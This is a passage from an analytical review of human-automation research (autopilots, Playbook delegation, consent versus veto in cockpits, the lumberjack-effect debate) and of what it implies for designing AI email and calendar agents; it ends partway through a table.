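The most likely reason is that setting a destination on the map and engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, while most typing sessions lasted only 5 to 15. Some of the commands were also urgent, and any delay increased the risk of losing a helicopter. Kirlik built a mathematical model to find out when switching would be worthwhile. In the model, the autopilot earns 1 point per second and manual flying earns M points. A typing session lasts 10 seconds on average and comes after 40 seconds without typing. Engaging the autopilot takes T seconds, during which the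 scout earns nothing and loses P points for each second of delay. Disengaging it takes one second.

A simpler calculation with the average times gives nearly the same results as the full model:

points per second, always manual = 40M / 50

points per second, autopilot only while typing = (40M + 10 − P × T) / (51 + T)

Suppose a person flies 40% better than the autopilot, so M is 1.4:

| Time to engage the autopilot | Always autopilot | Always manual | Autopilot while typing, delay costs nothing | Autopilot while typing, delay costs 5 points per second |
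| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.17 |
| 4 seconds | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| 8 seconds | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.44 |

If engaging the autopilot takes one second, the designers' plan is best. At eight seconds, about the time it took in the experiment, the plan has no advantage even when delay does no harm, and it is by far the worst choice when the typing is urgent. The person should then fly by hand throughout, or use the autopilot throughout if it flies better than they do.

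The model shows that the participants may have acted sensibly, but not that they reasoned this way. Kirlik could not precisely measure the harm from delay, and only five people took part. The two who used both modes may have taken over because the map cursor was too coarse to steer the scout to its cargo. Still, Berg and Sheridan had reported in 1985 that people in a flight simulation were similarly reluctant to use an autopilot because engaging it took too much time and effort.

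The work of engaging an email agent includes writing the instruction and checking the result. If explaining the history with a client takes four minutes and writing the reply takes three, the user should write the reply. In a usage log, this user looks the same as one who is too proud to delegate. An agent that starts by itself saves the user from writing the instruction only if it already has the history. Otherwise the user has to explain it while correcting the draft.

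### Calling a play

Delegation interfaces aim to make handing over a task easier while leaving the choice to the person. The best-known one is Playbook, which Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman modelled on sports teams. A team rehearses named plays, so a captain can start a complicated manoeuvre with a word or two and add details only where they matter.

Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, describe a similar design for soldiers who supervise several robots. Suppose a convoy is approaching, and the operator has two ground robots and a surveillance helicopter to check the road for bombs. The operator would proceed as follows:

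1. Choose a mission template, such as reconnaissance, surveillance, or finding and destroying bombs.
2. Fill in the details that the template requires.
3. Specify any of the optional details, and leave the rest to the automation.
4. Start the mission, at which point the planning screen becomes a monitoring screen.
5. Watch the overall status, or look more closely at one robot and take control of it if something goes wrong.

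The operator can therefore hand over a large task in a few words or a small one in great detail. Freedy and colleagues, like Calhoun later, wanted to spare people unpredictable changes, but they warned that such an interface could increase workload or slow switching between tasks.

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues tested a simple version of Playbook in 2005 with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants commanded up to eight robots against a team of the same size. They performed better when they could use both automated plays and manual control, though their workload rose slightly. In a further experiment, participants did better with flexible interfaces than with restricted ones when they had four robots, but not when they had eight. This limit matters because people with more robots presumably need more help. Freedy and colleagues, who included Parasuraman, wrote that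 the work had only "partially validated" the idea, on a relatively simple task.

In 2010, Tyler Shaw and colleagues tested what happens when no play fits the situation. Participants controlled three simulated drones with commands at up to three levels of abstraction, and at one point had to handle an event that called for manual control. Those who had the highest-level commands as well as manual control performed best and responded fastest to the event. This eases the concern that people who rely on plays will be slow to notice when one doesn't fit.

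However, Shaw's experiment had no fair control for the effect of letting people choose. Participants with the highest-level commands had more automation available than the others, and no condition had the machine call the same plays. These participants may have done better because the plays were useful, whoever called them. A yoked control group, like those in Bailey's experiments, would have shown whether people called the plays at good moments.

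Giving an AI agent a written instruction is like calling a play, in that the user names a goal and adds as many constraints as they like. The main difference is that a play has a fixed list of details, so the operator can see which ones are still open. An instruction like "Fix Thursday" has no such list, so the user may not realise that they have let the agent decide which appointment to move, whether to mention the medical one to the client, and whether to send the message or only draft it. Freedy and colleagues also expected the person and the robots to share a restricted language drawn from military doctrine, which leaves less room for misunderstanding than ordinary English.

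Free text lets users ask for things no designer foresaw. An agent could combine the two by turning an instruction into a short plan that marks the details it has filled in itself. The user would then correct a few choices instead of thinking of every constraint beforehand. Reviewing the plan takes time, so by Kirlik's reasoning it is worth doing for rescheduling a week but probably not for a single reply.

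### Whether the person or the AI should delegate

With a play or an instruction, the person decides what the machine will do. The AI could instead take all the work and pass some of it back. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues compared the two arrangements in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, a 2019 working paper that became a journal article in 2022. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, an image classifier from 2016, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the design separates the two kinds of delegation unusually well.

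In the first experiment, 449 people recruited online each saw 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals and chose the right label from ten. They earned five cents for each correct answer. One group worked alone. Another group could press a button to give any image to the AI, whose accuracy they knew, and they were paid for its answer as if it were their own.

For the third arrangement, people classified all the images, and the researchers worked out afterwards what would have happened if the AI had delegated. The AI estimated the probability that each of its answers was right. If the estimate was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone, the researchers counted the person's answer. Otherwise they counted the AI's answer.

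| Arrangement | Images labelled correctly |
| --- | --- |
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People choose what to give the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI chooses what to give people | 87.0% |
| Upper limit, if either one being right were enough | 89.9% |

People who could delegate did not do significantly better than people working alone, and they did worse than they would have by giving every image to the AI. When the AI delegated, the person and the AI together came close to the upper limit. They were less accurate than the AI alone for only three of the 146 people.

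A second experiment examined why people delegated badly. Participants rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. In the group that could delegate freely, they were right about 43% of the images they kept at the lowest rating, 52% at the second, 68% at the third and 87% at the highest. Their certainty therefore tracked their accuracy, and they should have given the AI every image they rated below the highest level. They gave it only 13% of the images.

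The researchers advised a second group to follow this rule and applied it automatically for a third group. Both groups handed over about a third of the images but were only 76.7% and 77.5% accurate, compared with 74.8% for the group without the rule. Even with a good rule, people were only as accurate as the AI working alone.

Fügener and colleagues attribute this to a lack of "metaknowledge", meaning people don't know what they know. Among the easier images, participants were more certain about the easiest ones. On images that fewer than 70% of people got right, their certainty was unrelated to difficulty. Someone who confuses two breeds of dog may feel just as sure as someone who can tell them apart.

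The researchers also conclude that participants were not reluctant to use the AI, but this is less convincing. Participants knew how accurate the AI was and still kept 87% of the images when they were free to choose. When reporting low certainty sent an image to the AI automatically, they reported higher certainty, and the researchers suggest that some may have done so to keep their images. In a later experiment, half the participants gave the AI at most one image in a hundred. Showing participants the correct answer, their own answer and the AI's after every image changed neither their accuracy nor how much they delegated.

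The AI delegated well because its scores were accurate. They averaged 0.769, and it got 77 of the 100 images right. Its accuracy fell to 54% on images blurrier than those it was trained on, while people working alone scored 48%. The AI and people together still reached about 63% with the best threshold, and they did better than either alone at any threshold below 0.95.

A language model with badly calibrated confidence, like one of those in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, would have no such advantage, because it would keep tasks it was about to get wrong and return ones it could have done. The experiment therefore supports giving the choice to whichever party better judges its own limits, which has to be checked for each model and kind of task. It doesn't show how well people delegate to today's language models, which can also explain their uncertainty and ask questions.

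People's choices may also improve with better information. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) found that human-AI teams performed better when people were told more about the AI and the subject matter. This is more encouraging than Fügener's result with feedback. A description of what the AI is good at can help someone predict how it will do on the next case, while seeing individual right and wrong answers may not. An email agent could, for instance, tell users that it rarely makes mistakes with time zones but often misjudges which meetings are flexible.

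### What users know that the agent doesn't

Labelling photographs is an unfavourable test for user control, because each image has one right answer and the person's wishes don't affect it. When the email agent offers the client four o'clock, the right answer depends partly on what the user wants. Only the user may know about the dispute with the client, or that they would rather skip the call than miss the school pick-up. If they handle that message themselves, their choice reflects information that no confidence score includes. The same is true when they decide that a task would take longer to explain than to do, as Kirlik's participants apparently did.

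Users' choices are much less informative when they depend on users' estimates of how well they would do the task themselves, especially if the task is hard and they rarely learn whether they were right. Someone who checks a contract for missing clauses without the agent's help may never find out what they overlooked. Their confidence could be as unrelated to the task's difficulty as participants' confidence was for the hardest images in Fügener's study.

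Many tasks require judging both what the agent may do and which cases are too hard for it, and a designer can leave the first judgement to the user and the second to the agent. For example, the user could give the agent standing permission to reschedule internal meetings, with limits on which ones may move, and the agent could return the cases it is unsure about. This would work only if the agent's confidence is accurate and it can recognise when the user's wishes are unclear as well as when the facts are.

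When users turn down an agent's help, a designer can test whether the effort of using the agent is the reason by reducing that effort, for example with a one-word command for a common task. If people then use the agent much more, they were probably right to avoid it before. If they still refuse, they may be overconfident, or they may have information about the task that the agent lacks. To find out which, the designer would have to compare the quality of their work with the agent's.

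## Experiments on consent, veto and forced handover

When a machine proposes to take over a task, the user only has to judge a specific offer, rather than notice that help would be useful. Aviation researchers call this "management by consent". They call a veto "management by exception", because the pilot steps in only in exceptional cases.

### What pilots prefer

*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots by Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter, compared attitudes to consent, veto and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, and most often gave control as their reason. They leaned more towards a veto when time was short, workload was high, or the task wasn't critical.

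Automation had surprised 78.2% of them at some point, and many thought that overriding it was too easy, too difficult, or both. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, adds that more than three quarters of the reported problems with overriding came from reprogramming the system, not from taking manual control. This matters for a veto because the user often has to do more than stop the machine. An email user who vetoes four o'clock, for example, still has to tell the agent, or the client, what to do instead.

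People sometimes keep control even when this harms their results. Lehman (2019) found that participants tended to keep tasks for themselves even when the automation was highly reliable and doing the tasks themselves made them run out of time. In *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019), operators performed better with a fixed level of automation than when they could choose the level. The survey is therefore good evidence that pilots would accept a system that asks first, but not that they would make good decisions when asked.

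### When nobody answers

Consent and veto lead to different results only when the user doesn't answer in time. Suppose a user answers a share a of the agent's proposals in time, always correctly. As in the earlier worked example, p is the probability that the user wants the action, B is what a wanted action saves and C is what an unwanted one costs. Leaving out the time it takes to read the proposals, which is the same for both,

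value of consent = a × pB

value of veto = a × pB + (1 − a) × (pB − (1 − p)C)

The veto is better when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or when p is above C / (B + C), which is Horvitz's threshold for acting without asking. If B is 10 minutes and C is 40, this threshold is 0.80. If the user answers 60% of proposals and p is 0.9, consent saves 5.4 minutes on average and a veto saves 7.4. If p is 0.5, consent saves 3 minutes and a veto loses 3.

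The choice between consent and veto therefore matters more when the user is often away, but the user's absence doesn't determine which is better. The pilots' exceptions fit this fairly well. A mistake in a minor task does little harm, which lowers C, and leaving a task undone is worse under time pressure, which raises B.

The calculation assumes that people who answer have understood the proposal. Olson and Sarter's next experiment shows how often this is false.

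### Conflicts that pilots approved

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents. Air traffic control sent clearances (instructions such as a new altitude or route), and the aircraft's automation proposed how to carry them out. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or step in.

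*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong, for example an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or carries it out in an unwanted way.

The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

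Olson gives an example of automation doing too much. A controller moves an arriving aircraft to a parallel runway, and the pilot enters the new runway in the flight computer, which then deletes the altitude restrictions for the descent. Its designers assumed that a change of runway usually means landing in the opposite direction, which requires a new descent plan. But the controller still expects the pilot to meet the old restrictions. The pilot checks the display for the new runway, finds it, and has no reason to look for the deleted restrictions.

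An email agent could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the user approves "move the client's call to four o'clock", and the agent deletes the old calendar entry, which held the user's notes, and creates a new one. The user sees the call at the right time and doesn't discover that the notes are gone until five minutes before it starts.

Olson and Sarter attribute the missed conflicts to poor feedback and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do. Olson reports that even among pilots who opened one page with the information they needed, nearly 25% missed the error because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

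In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that pilots detected fewer conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in automation. The first result makes sense, since people are less likely to question an instruction from someone they trust. An email user might likewise approve a bad proposal because a message from their manager prompted it. The second result is odd, because distrust should make people check more carefully. Perhaps pilots who distrusted the automation had used it less and knew less about how it behaved.

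Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their current aircraft were the least likely to notice when the automation behaved inappropriately, so detection didn't improve steadily with experience. Olson suggests that these pilots had forgotten some of their initial training and hadn't yet gained enough experience to make up for it.

Loading clearances into the flight computer automatically made approval easier, but pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice when a clearance told them to "descend" to an altitude above them. The aircraft then climbed, and some pilots began looking for a fault in the autopilot. Entering a clearance by hand is tedious, but it makes the pilot read the numbers. Olson also cites research in which automation freed pilots from details and gave them a better grasp of the overall route, so automatic loading may make some errors easier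 to notice and others harder.

Adding a second approver may not help much. Olson reports that the second crew member catches relatively few errors, because both pilots have a similar picture of the situation.

Every pilot in this experiment worked under consent, so it can't show whether a veto would have been better or worse. But a pilot who sees nothing wrong with a proposal won't veto it either. Experimenters have rarely tested vetoes directly. Lorenz and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to object before the system acted, but they were mainly studying what happens when automation fails.

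### Suggested and imposed help for Army pilots

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, report 2026-02), compares consent with forced handover. In the study, 24 qualified Army aviators, with about 2,600 flight hours on average, worked on the laboratory's version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. One of its tasks was to retune a radio when they heard their call sign. Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of four conditions.

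The researchers considered body signals too unreliable to act on, so they instead used a workload model that gave each of the 192 possible combinations of task states a score in advance. During the session, the software looked up the current score and forecast the score five seconds ahead, using its access to the scenario's upcoming events. When the score rose above an upper limit, the software picked the task whose automation would help most. When the score fell below a lower limit, it picked a task to give back.

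In the "voluntary" conditions, a switch in the corner of the screen then turned red to suggest handing the task over, or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided. In the "forced" conditions, the software made the change itself, and the aviator could neither refuse nor reverse it. "Voluntary" therefore meant consenting to a suggestion that the software had timed. The automation scored about 80% on most tasks, roughly as well as a novice or slightly better, so accepting every suggestion was not always wise.

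The researchers also varied the display. The "opaque" version had only the switches. The "transparent" version added a panel with a graph of estimated workload, the limits that triggered a change, and some settings for how the system made its decisions.

| | Suggested, no panel | Suggested, panel | Imposed, no panel | Imposed, panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 61.8 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 62.2 |
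| Multitasking efficiency | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Warning lights score | 66.6 | 67.3 | 63.8 | 67.6 |
| Radio score | 61.7 | 76.7 | 47.7 | 40.8 |
| Awareness: perception (0 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Awareness: comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Awareness: projection (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Watching the fuel task during automation | 12.4% | 13.6% | 18.0% | 33.3% |

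(Higher is better for the rows from multitasking to projection.)

Asking first had its clearest effect on situation awareness. For the ten awareness measures combined, η² was 0.58. This statistic ranges from 0 to 1 and measures the share of variation that a condition accounts for, excluding variation from other sources. Most of the benefit was in comprehension, where scores averaged 0.84 with suggestions and 0.64 with imposed changes.

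The comprehension score may partly measure how well the aviators remembered what had been automated. The only example Vogl and colleagues give of a comprehension question is which tasks had been automated at any point in the previous round, and someone who approved each change has an advantage in answering that. Knowing what the machine has taken over is useful, but it doesn't prove a better understanding of the flight. On perception questions, such as which lights were currently on, the aviators did significantly worse with suggestions, at 0.56 against 0.64.

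Asking people for consent first did not significantly change the combined workload measure (p = 0.205), and average workload ratings differed by less than one point. In Bailey's experiment, however, having to ask for help raised people's workload. The two experiments differ in many ways, but answering a suggestion is probably less work than constantly wondering whether to ask for help. If so, asking for consent avoids much of the effort that led Rouse to favour machine invocation.

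The aviators also did much better at the radio task when the software suggested changes than when it imposed them, averaging about 69 against 44. Vogl and colleagues included this score in their workload measures, so they say little about it in their summary. Imposed changes may have lowered the scores because the software sometimes took over the radio halfway through an aviator's message, but the researchers didn't test this.

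The forced conditions removed both the right to refuse a change and the ability to undo it. A system that acts first but lets people take the task back might therefore provide most of the benefit of consent. Testing this would require a third arrangement, in which the software makes the change and the pilot can reverse it at any time.

### How long people watch

Vogl and colleagues conclude that trust depends on whether the software asks first, but their separate measures of trust support this much less than their combined measure does. The combined measure favoured suggestions over imposed changes (η² = 0.34). Neither part of the trust questionnaire differed significantly between the two, nor did the share of time that the aviators left work to the automation. How much the aviators looked at the fuel task while the software was managing it was the only separate measure to show a significant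 effect, and only just (p = 0.049).

The researchers took less watching as a sign of more trust. But pilots might also watch less after approving a change because they already know about it. When the software changes something without asking, they may have to look around to find out what is different, so the extra watching could reflect surprise rather than distrust.

The experiment can't support the report's claim that the aviators' trust was better calibrated when the system asked, even if they did trust it more. The automation was right about 80% of the time throughout, so looking away from it could just as well have been complacency.

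### The extra panel

Vogl and colleagues report that, surprisingly, the transparent display increased workload and harmed multitasking. They attribute this to the extra panel, which gave busy people one more thing to scan, and recommend hiding such information by default during demanding flights. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, an earlier review from the same laboratory (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), instead advised that automation should explain its decisions, especially when it takes or gives back control.

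The report's own figures weigh against this explanation, although it is plausible. Only two separate workload measures differed significantly between the displays, multitasking efficiency and the warning lights score, and both were better with the panel. Workload ratings were about 61 with and without it. The report also says that hiding the panel improved projection, but the average projection score was 0.63 with the panel and 0.29 without it.

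The most likely cause is a misread minus sign. The researchers put a minus sign in front of performance scores so that higher numbers would always mean more workload. Multitasking efficiency became −0.83 and −0.76 with the panel and −0.64 and −0.62 without it. Anyone who overlooks the minus signs will think the panel increased workload, when the figures mean it was lower. The combined statistical test doesn't resolve this, because it can show that two displays differ without showing which is better.

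The panel's one apparent disadvantage was lower comprehension, mainly when the software imposed its changes. The cause could be the panel's information, the space it took up, or its settings. Separating these would require testing a panel of the same size with nothing useful on it, and another with the information but no settings.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) is more favourable to transparency. It reviewed 17 experiments and found a promising effect on awareness and performance, without extra workload, when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. Results varied with the task and with how well designers had built the information into the main display, so a short explanation inside the proposal might work better than a separate panel.

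### Letting people choose what they see

A designer could avoid the problem by letting people open the details only when they want them. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments, the first with 73 students. On each mission, the software recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles, and participants then chose between them. The software was right 80% of the time.

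The basic display showed how much weight the software gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. The detailed display also showed how the software had calculated each vehicle's scores, including conditions such as rain. If the software had left rain out of its calculations, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, so a careful participant could catch the mistake. Participants had the basic display for 50 missions and the detailed one for another 50, and could choose between them for the remaining 50.

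When they could choose, participants opened the detailed display on 41% of missions. They did so more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would reduce their bonus by more. Their decisions were no more accurate when they had the choice than when they had either display all the time. The detailed display made decisions faster in these experiments but didn't improve accuracy. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled the results with their earlier work, they found that more transparency improved accuracy and trust and reduced decision time and perceived workload.

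A "show details" button on an email agent's proposals would therefore probably do no harm, but users can't be relied on to press it when the stakes are high. The agent should show the important details without waiting for a click if an action is hard to reverse. However, Tatasciore and colleagues note that transparency can make people more inclined to agree with a machine, including when it is wrong.

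### Timing and manners

An agent's proposal to take over a task also interrupts the person doing it. Brian Bailey and Joseph Konstan reported in 2006 that people made twice as many errors when a second task interrupted them during a task as when it arrived between tasks. This is another reason why help that arrives in response to overload can backfire.

In 2002, Daniel McFarlane compared ways of timing interruptions to people playing a demanding computer game. When participants had to respond immediately, they dealt with the interruptions promptly but made more mistakes in the game. They did well overall when they could choose when to respond, but sometimes put the interrupting task off for too long. Waiting for a natural break is therefore a good policy for most calendar clashes, but not for urgent problems such as an engine failure.

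In 2004 Parasuraman and Christopher Miller tested what they called the etiquette of automation. Participants worked on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery while an aid helped them diagnose engine faults. The rude version interrupted without warning and urged them to move to the next step before they had finished the last one. The polite version was patient and did not interrupt. People diagnosed faults better with the polite version, and they did about as well with a polite aid of low reliability as with a rude one of high reliability.

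Politeness also increased trust, but it doesn't make an aid more accurate, so users may trust a polite aid more than they should.

Notices of changes involve a similar trade-off. Olson recommends using colour, brightness or sound to draw attention to what automation is doing, because pilots miss subtle indications. But a notice that draws attention takes it away from something else. The suggestions in the Army study were fairly discreet, since a switch changed colour and the aviator could finish a radio call before looking at it. This may partly explain why asking first added no detectable workload. A pop-up window that blocks the screen until the user answers could have quite different results.

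Timing matters even more for a veto, because the time to object runs out whether or not the user has seen the notice. If the email agent gives ten minutes' warning while the user is in an hour-long meeting, the veto is in practice a forced handover. Starting the ten minutes when the user opens the notice would give them a chance to object, but an urgent reply might then go out too late.

The wording of a proposal can also help, mainly by including side effects that people wouldn't think to look for. A user shown only "Move call to four o'clock" may check the time and approve it without realizing that the agent will also delete the notes and email six people.

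### Informed consent and formal consent

Consent protects people only if they can recognise a bad proposal and refuse it. Olson describes an experiment on a flight-planning aid that sometimes did not account for where dangerous weather was heading. Pilots often followed its risky suggestions. They had full authority to refuse, but Olson argues that people can in practice lose their authority to an aid when its reasoning is too complex for them to assess.

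Approval prompts in AI products can also give users authority over decisions they can't judge well. A user is much better at judging whether a four o'clock appointment suits them than whether a 300-line change to a program is safe. Asking permission for both gives the user the same formal authority over each, but their approval of the program change may add little. In that case, the agent should show the user something they can judge, such as test results or a short list of what will change. If it can't, the designer needs another safeguard, such as an independent check or a reliable way to undo the action.

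A company can copy Olson and Sarter's method to measure whether its users' consent is informed. If users agree in advance, it could mix harmless but clearly wrong proposals in with the real ones and block the wrong ones from taking effect. If users refuse the planted proposals no more often than the good ones, their approval doesn't indicate whether a proposal is good. The company should include planted proposals that do more than the user asked for, since pilots missed that kind most often.

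## Experiments on what happens when the automation fails

An agent that acts alone gives the user no proposal to check. If it moves a client's call to the wrong Thursday, the user has to spot the mistake in the finished calendar, no matter who switched the agent on. To study how well people notice and cope with such failures, experimenters let them get used to a reliable aid and then make it fail.

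### The routine-failure trade-off

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They wanted to test what Wickens calls the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The more a machine does, the better people should perform while it works and the worse they should perform when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of software that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate, but its errors should do more damage.

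Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so Onnasch and her co-authors ranked each experiment's conditions twice, by degree of automation and by result, treating two results as tied unless they differed significantly. Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 if every increase in automation improves the result and −1 if every increase makes it worse.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
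| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task while it works | 8 | 0.29 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Tau measures how consistent a pattern is, not how large the harm is. If people catch 95%, 94% and 93% of errors at three increasing degrees of automation, and the differences are significant, tau is −1. It would also be −1 if they caught 95%, 60% and 20%. A designer therefore can't use the meta-analysis to estimate how much worse off a more automated agent would leave its user.

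The benefit during normal operation is well supported. The harm after a breakdown is less certain, since five of the nine experiments found it, three found no relationship and one found the opposite. The workload result is weaker than Onnasch and her co-authors report. They give a p-value of about 0.05, but their t statistic, −1.28 across 12 experiments, corresponds to about 0.11. They also counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, so their measure of awareness overlaps with their measure of how badly people respond to failure.

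The trade-off was steepest in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Average tau was 0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 for manual work after a breakdown. An email agent makes the same change when it picks four o'clock itself instead of only pointing out the clash. Onnasch and her co-authors suggest that people who choose the action themselves keep better track of the situation and so are better prepared to take over.

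This is the finding designers would most like to rely on, but only two of the six experiments measured manual work after a breakdown, and the same three researchers, Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Onnasch, ran both. Rovira's battlefield simulation gives the finding some independent support, because wrong recommendations misled people there but wrong information in a plain list did not. These results give some reason to treat choosing an action as a special step, though the evidence is weaker than the figure of −0.90 suggests.

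### Wrong advice and lost practice

An automated aid can stop working, or it can keep working but make mistakes. If the email agent loses access to the calendar, the user will soon know, and then has to remember what was going on and how to do the work. If the agent books the wrong Thursday, the user has to notice the mistake before they can step in.

In 2008, Manzey and colleagues reported that people followed wrong advice from an automated aid and had lost some of their manual skill when they had to work without it. In an experiment the group published in 2012, more automation went with better performance while the aid worked (tau 0.91) and worse performance once people had to work by hand (tau −0.82).

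Complacency, which means checking a machine too little because it usually works, may explain only some of the cases in which people follow wrong advice, though it is often blamed for them. Someone who accepts a wrong diagnosis may have looked at the gauges and believed the aid anyway, so reminders to check would help only those who hadn't looked. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, trace the concern about complacent pilots to Earl Wiener in 1981.

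Such experiments also don't quite test the loss of skill that people fear from AI agents, such as a manager forgetting over two years how to handle a difficult client. Participants learn a task and then stop practising it for a few hours at most. They may do badly afterwards because they never learned it well, or because they don't know what state the system is in.

In the 2001 experiment by Bernd Lorenz and colleagues, people had 45 seconds to veto what the system was about to do, and the system failed on 10% of trials. The meta-analysis includes two experiments that the group published in 2002. More automation went with worse manual performance after a breakdown in one (tau −0.33) and better performance in the other (tau 0.33).

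These results may be mixed partly because automation frees time that people can spend either watching the machine or doing something else. Someone with a single task in a laboratory may watch more closely than before, but a person who has handed their email to an agent almost certainly has other work to do, which is usually why they handed it over.

A failure rate of 10% also means that people see about five failures in 50 trials, which is enough for them to learn to expect failures. Merlo and colleagues reported in 2000 that people often miss the first failure and get better at detecting later ones. An email agent that makes one serious mistake in a thousand messages gives its user hardly any of this practice, so users probably catch a smaller share of a good agent's mistakes than people catch in the laboratory.

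### Professional operators

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubt that the trade-off applies to trained professionals doing complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they concluded that there was little evidence for it after examining the four experiments in the meta-analysis whose participants weren't students. Airline pilots did better with more automation. The meta-analysis recorded no effects for air traffic controllers. Of the two experiments with military personnel, one found no difference in performance and the other found that more automation worsened performance even when nothing had failed.

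But most of these experiments could not have found the trade-off, because only the one with controllers, by Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman, measured manual performance after the automation failed. Its results also fit the trade-off better than the meta-analysis suggests. The controllers performed significantly better with the aid when it worked normally (p = 0.01). They tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but not significantly (p = 0.14).

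Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. A computer system helped the crews carry out procedures at three degrees of automation, and they also worked without it. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Workload did not fall as expected, and the crews did not handle failures worse with more automation.

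Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which is about what happens when people lose automated help or get bad help. Their most important objection was that the computer system kept working when a valve in the plant stuck. A system that helps people through a procedure may well help them deal with a stuck valve.

Both kinds of failure matter for an AI agent, which may misread the client's message or may read everything correctly while the client's shared calendar is out of date. The nuclear experiment is relevant to the second kind but provides little evidence about the first, which is the one that worries most people about agents.

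Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of awareness, which had crews rate how important various plant readings were. An operator could do this well from general knowledge without knowing whether a particular valve was open. The objection is serious because the rise in awareness was the experiment's only positive finding against the lumberjack effect. A user may likewise know that medical appointments matter more than client calls without knowing that the agent has just moved one.

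The experiment was also small. With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations (of the differences within crews). Jamieson and Skraaning had no measure of performance when everything was working, so they couldn't compare the two sides of the trade-off. Operators also reported feeling more out of the loop at higher degrees of automation, which Wickens and colleagues thought deserved more weight. These reports are some evidence of a problem, since experienced operators may sense that they are falling behind before their results show it, but they don't show that the operators failed to cope.

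Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. They see no reason to disregard null results, because they suspect that the effects outside the laboratory are trivially small. But eight crews are too few to show that an effect is trivially small. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis included too few professionals and call the question open.

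The disagreement about nuclear operators has limited relevance to AI agents, because most people who use agents are in a different position. The nuclear crews had years of training, written procedures and colleagues beside them, and they had no competing task. People who use an email agent know their own work well, but they are closer to the students in that they have no training in supervising an agent or recognising its typical mistakes, and they are doing other things at the same time.

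Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether "degree of automation" means much in a complicated system, and this argument applies more directly to agents. Several airlines wrote policies that ranked cockpit automation in simple levels, then dropped them after some experience because pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in many different combinations. An agent that may send internal mail freely, needs approval to email clients and can't touch the calendar has no obvious level either, so a designer has to ask how each of these permissions could fail.

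### Failures when people delegate

People who choose what to hand over might stay alert enough to get the benefits of automation without the harm. *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) tested this idea with 16 employees of Idaho National Laboratory. The participants ran a simulated plant that mixed an invented chemical for two customers, and had to keep seven readings, such as tank levels and concentrations, within limits. After a day of training, each participant spent 80 minutes with each of four arrangements, over four days.

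In the manual arrangement, participants did everything. In the second, which amounts to consent, the software proposed each correction and participants confirmed or dismissed it. In the adaptable arrangement, participants could hand over any of four parts of the plant, with some limits on the sequence. In the last, the software ran the whole plant unless participants intervened. Some events were routine, such as customers changing their orders. In others, the automation failed or a pump began to lose flow without any explicit warning.

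| Arrangement | Order changes | Faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | 18.6 s | 5.8 s |
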